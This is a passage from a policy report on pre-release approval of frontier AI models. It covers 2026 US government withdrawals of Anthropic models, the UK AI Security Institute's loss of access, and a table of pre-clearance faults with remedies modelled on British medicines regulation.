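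AI companies have already delayed or withheld some products in Europe. Google opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023 but didn't launch it in the EU until two months later. Anthropic opened Claude to the public in Britain and the United States in July 2023, but not in the EU until May 2024. When Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI made changes and restored it in about four weeks. Meta denied companies based in the EU a licence to use its multimodal Llama 4 models, released in 2025. Europe's privacy and technology rules probably explain much of this, and companies did it even though the EU is a far bigger market than Britain.

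British customers can also miss out when Britain has no AI law. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 but didn't offer it in the UK until about two months later.

AISI's access has been even less secure. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold the models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official said that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

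Anthropic also restricted the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a report in *The Telegraph* that the White House changed its mind in October after Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, lobbied behind the scenes.

Britain lost access in September even though it had no approval law, which weakens the claim that not legislating protects AISI's access. But the October reversal shows how much Britain depends on American goodwill, which it could lose by passing a law aimed at American companies. Under an approval law, a developer that wanted British customers would have to let the regulator test its model. If the American government forbade the testing, the developer could obey both governments only by staying out of Britain.

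Reynolds's objection is therefore a good argument for keeping the rule narrow, recognising American test results and coordinating with other countries before it takes effect, but a weaker argument against having a rule at all. Britain could also pass the law but delay enforcing it until the United States or the EU adopted something similar, although developers would then have little reason to prepare.

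### The American interventions of 2026

The United States briefly withheld models from its own public while British ministers worried about losing access to them. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for voluntary government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare gave this account in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* and considered the result a licensing system in practice.

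According to a critical account by the Cato Institute, Anthropic had decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models, and said it had tested the model with officials and received assurances that it was safe. The government then barred foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States. Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it had such difficulty telling which users were foreign nationals.

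Officials had acted on another private organisation's claim that somebody could get past Fable's safeguards. According to Cato, they justified the ban with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation. Anthropic then negotiated in private to have the ban lifted. Fable came back with tighter safeguards and handed more requests to weaker models.

This is an imperfect test of pre-clearance. Anthropic's models were already in use, so forcing the company to withdraw them was closer to suspending a medicine than to refusing to approve one. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 was closer to pre-clearance, although OpenAI had agreed to it. The danger may have been real, but nobody published the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 19-day shutdown prevented serious harm or just interrupted people's work.

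Cato opposes drug-style approval for AI, but concedes that an established approval process is better than this one. An agency such as the FDA must decide on technical grounds, Congress oversees it, and companies get some due process. The table uses that comparison to separate the faults that any pre-clearance system would have from those that better rules could mostly remove. The classification is this report's judgement, not Cato's.

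| Fault | Where it comes from | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Users wait for a good model | Pre-clearance itself | More assessors and a time limit |
| Small developers struggle to pay for testing | Pre-clearance itself | A compute threshold and fee waivers |
| Officials fear a bad approval more than a delay | Pre-clearance itself | Published waiting times and estimates of lost benefits |
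| Developers cannot tell what would make a model too dangerous | Missing criteria | Published tests and limits |
| Nobody outside can check the decision | Missing reasons | A public report, with dangerous details removed |
| The developer has to bargain for its product's return | Missing appeal | A hearing, then a court |
| Officials favour or punish particular companies | Both | Independent advisers, written reasons and an appeal |

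British medicines law already deals with most of the procedural faults through the test in regulation 58, hearings before the CHM and published reports on refusals. A British AI regulator would also need a power like the MHRA's to suspend a product urgently, because waiting for a full hearing could leave a dangerous model in use for weeks. But the regulator should have to give the developer written reasons at once and reconsider the suspension by a fixed date.

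Publishing criteria would be harder for AI than for drugs, because testing methods are immature. A ban on "unreasonably dangerous" models would give developers very little guidance. Testable limits, like the attack budget suggested earlier, would give them much more, but a model could pass every published test and still have a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to look for. The regulator would therefore need some discretion to act on new dangers. If it stopped a model on those grounds, it could publish the new test afterwards so that later developers knew what to expect.
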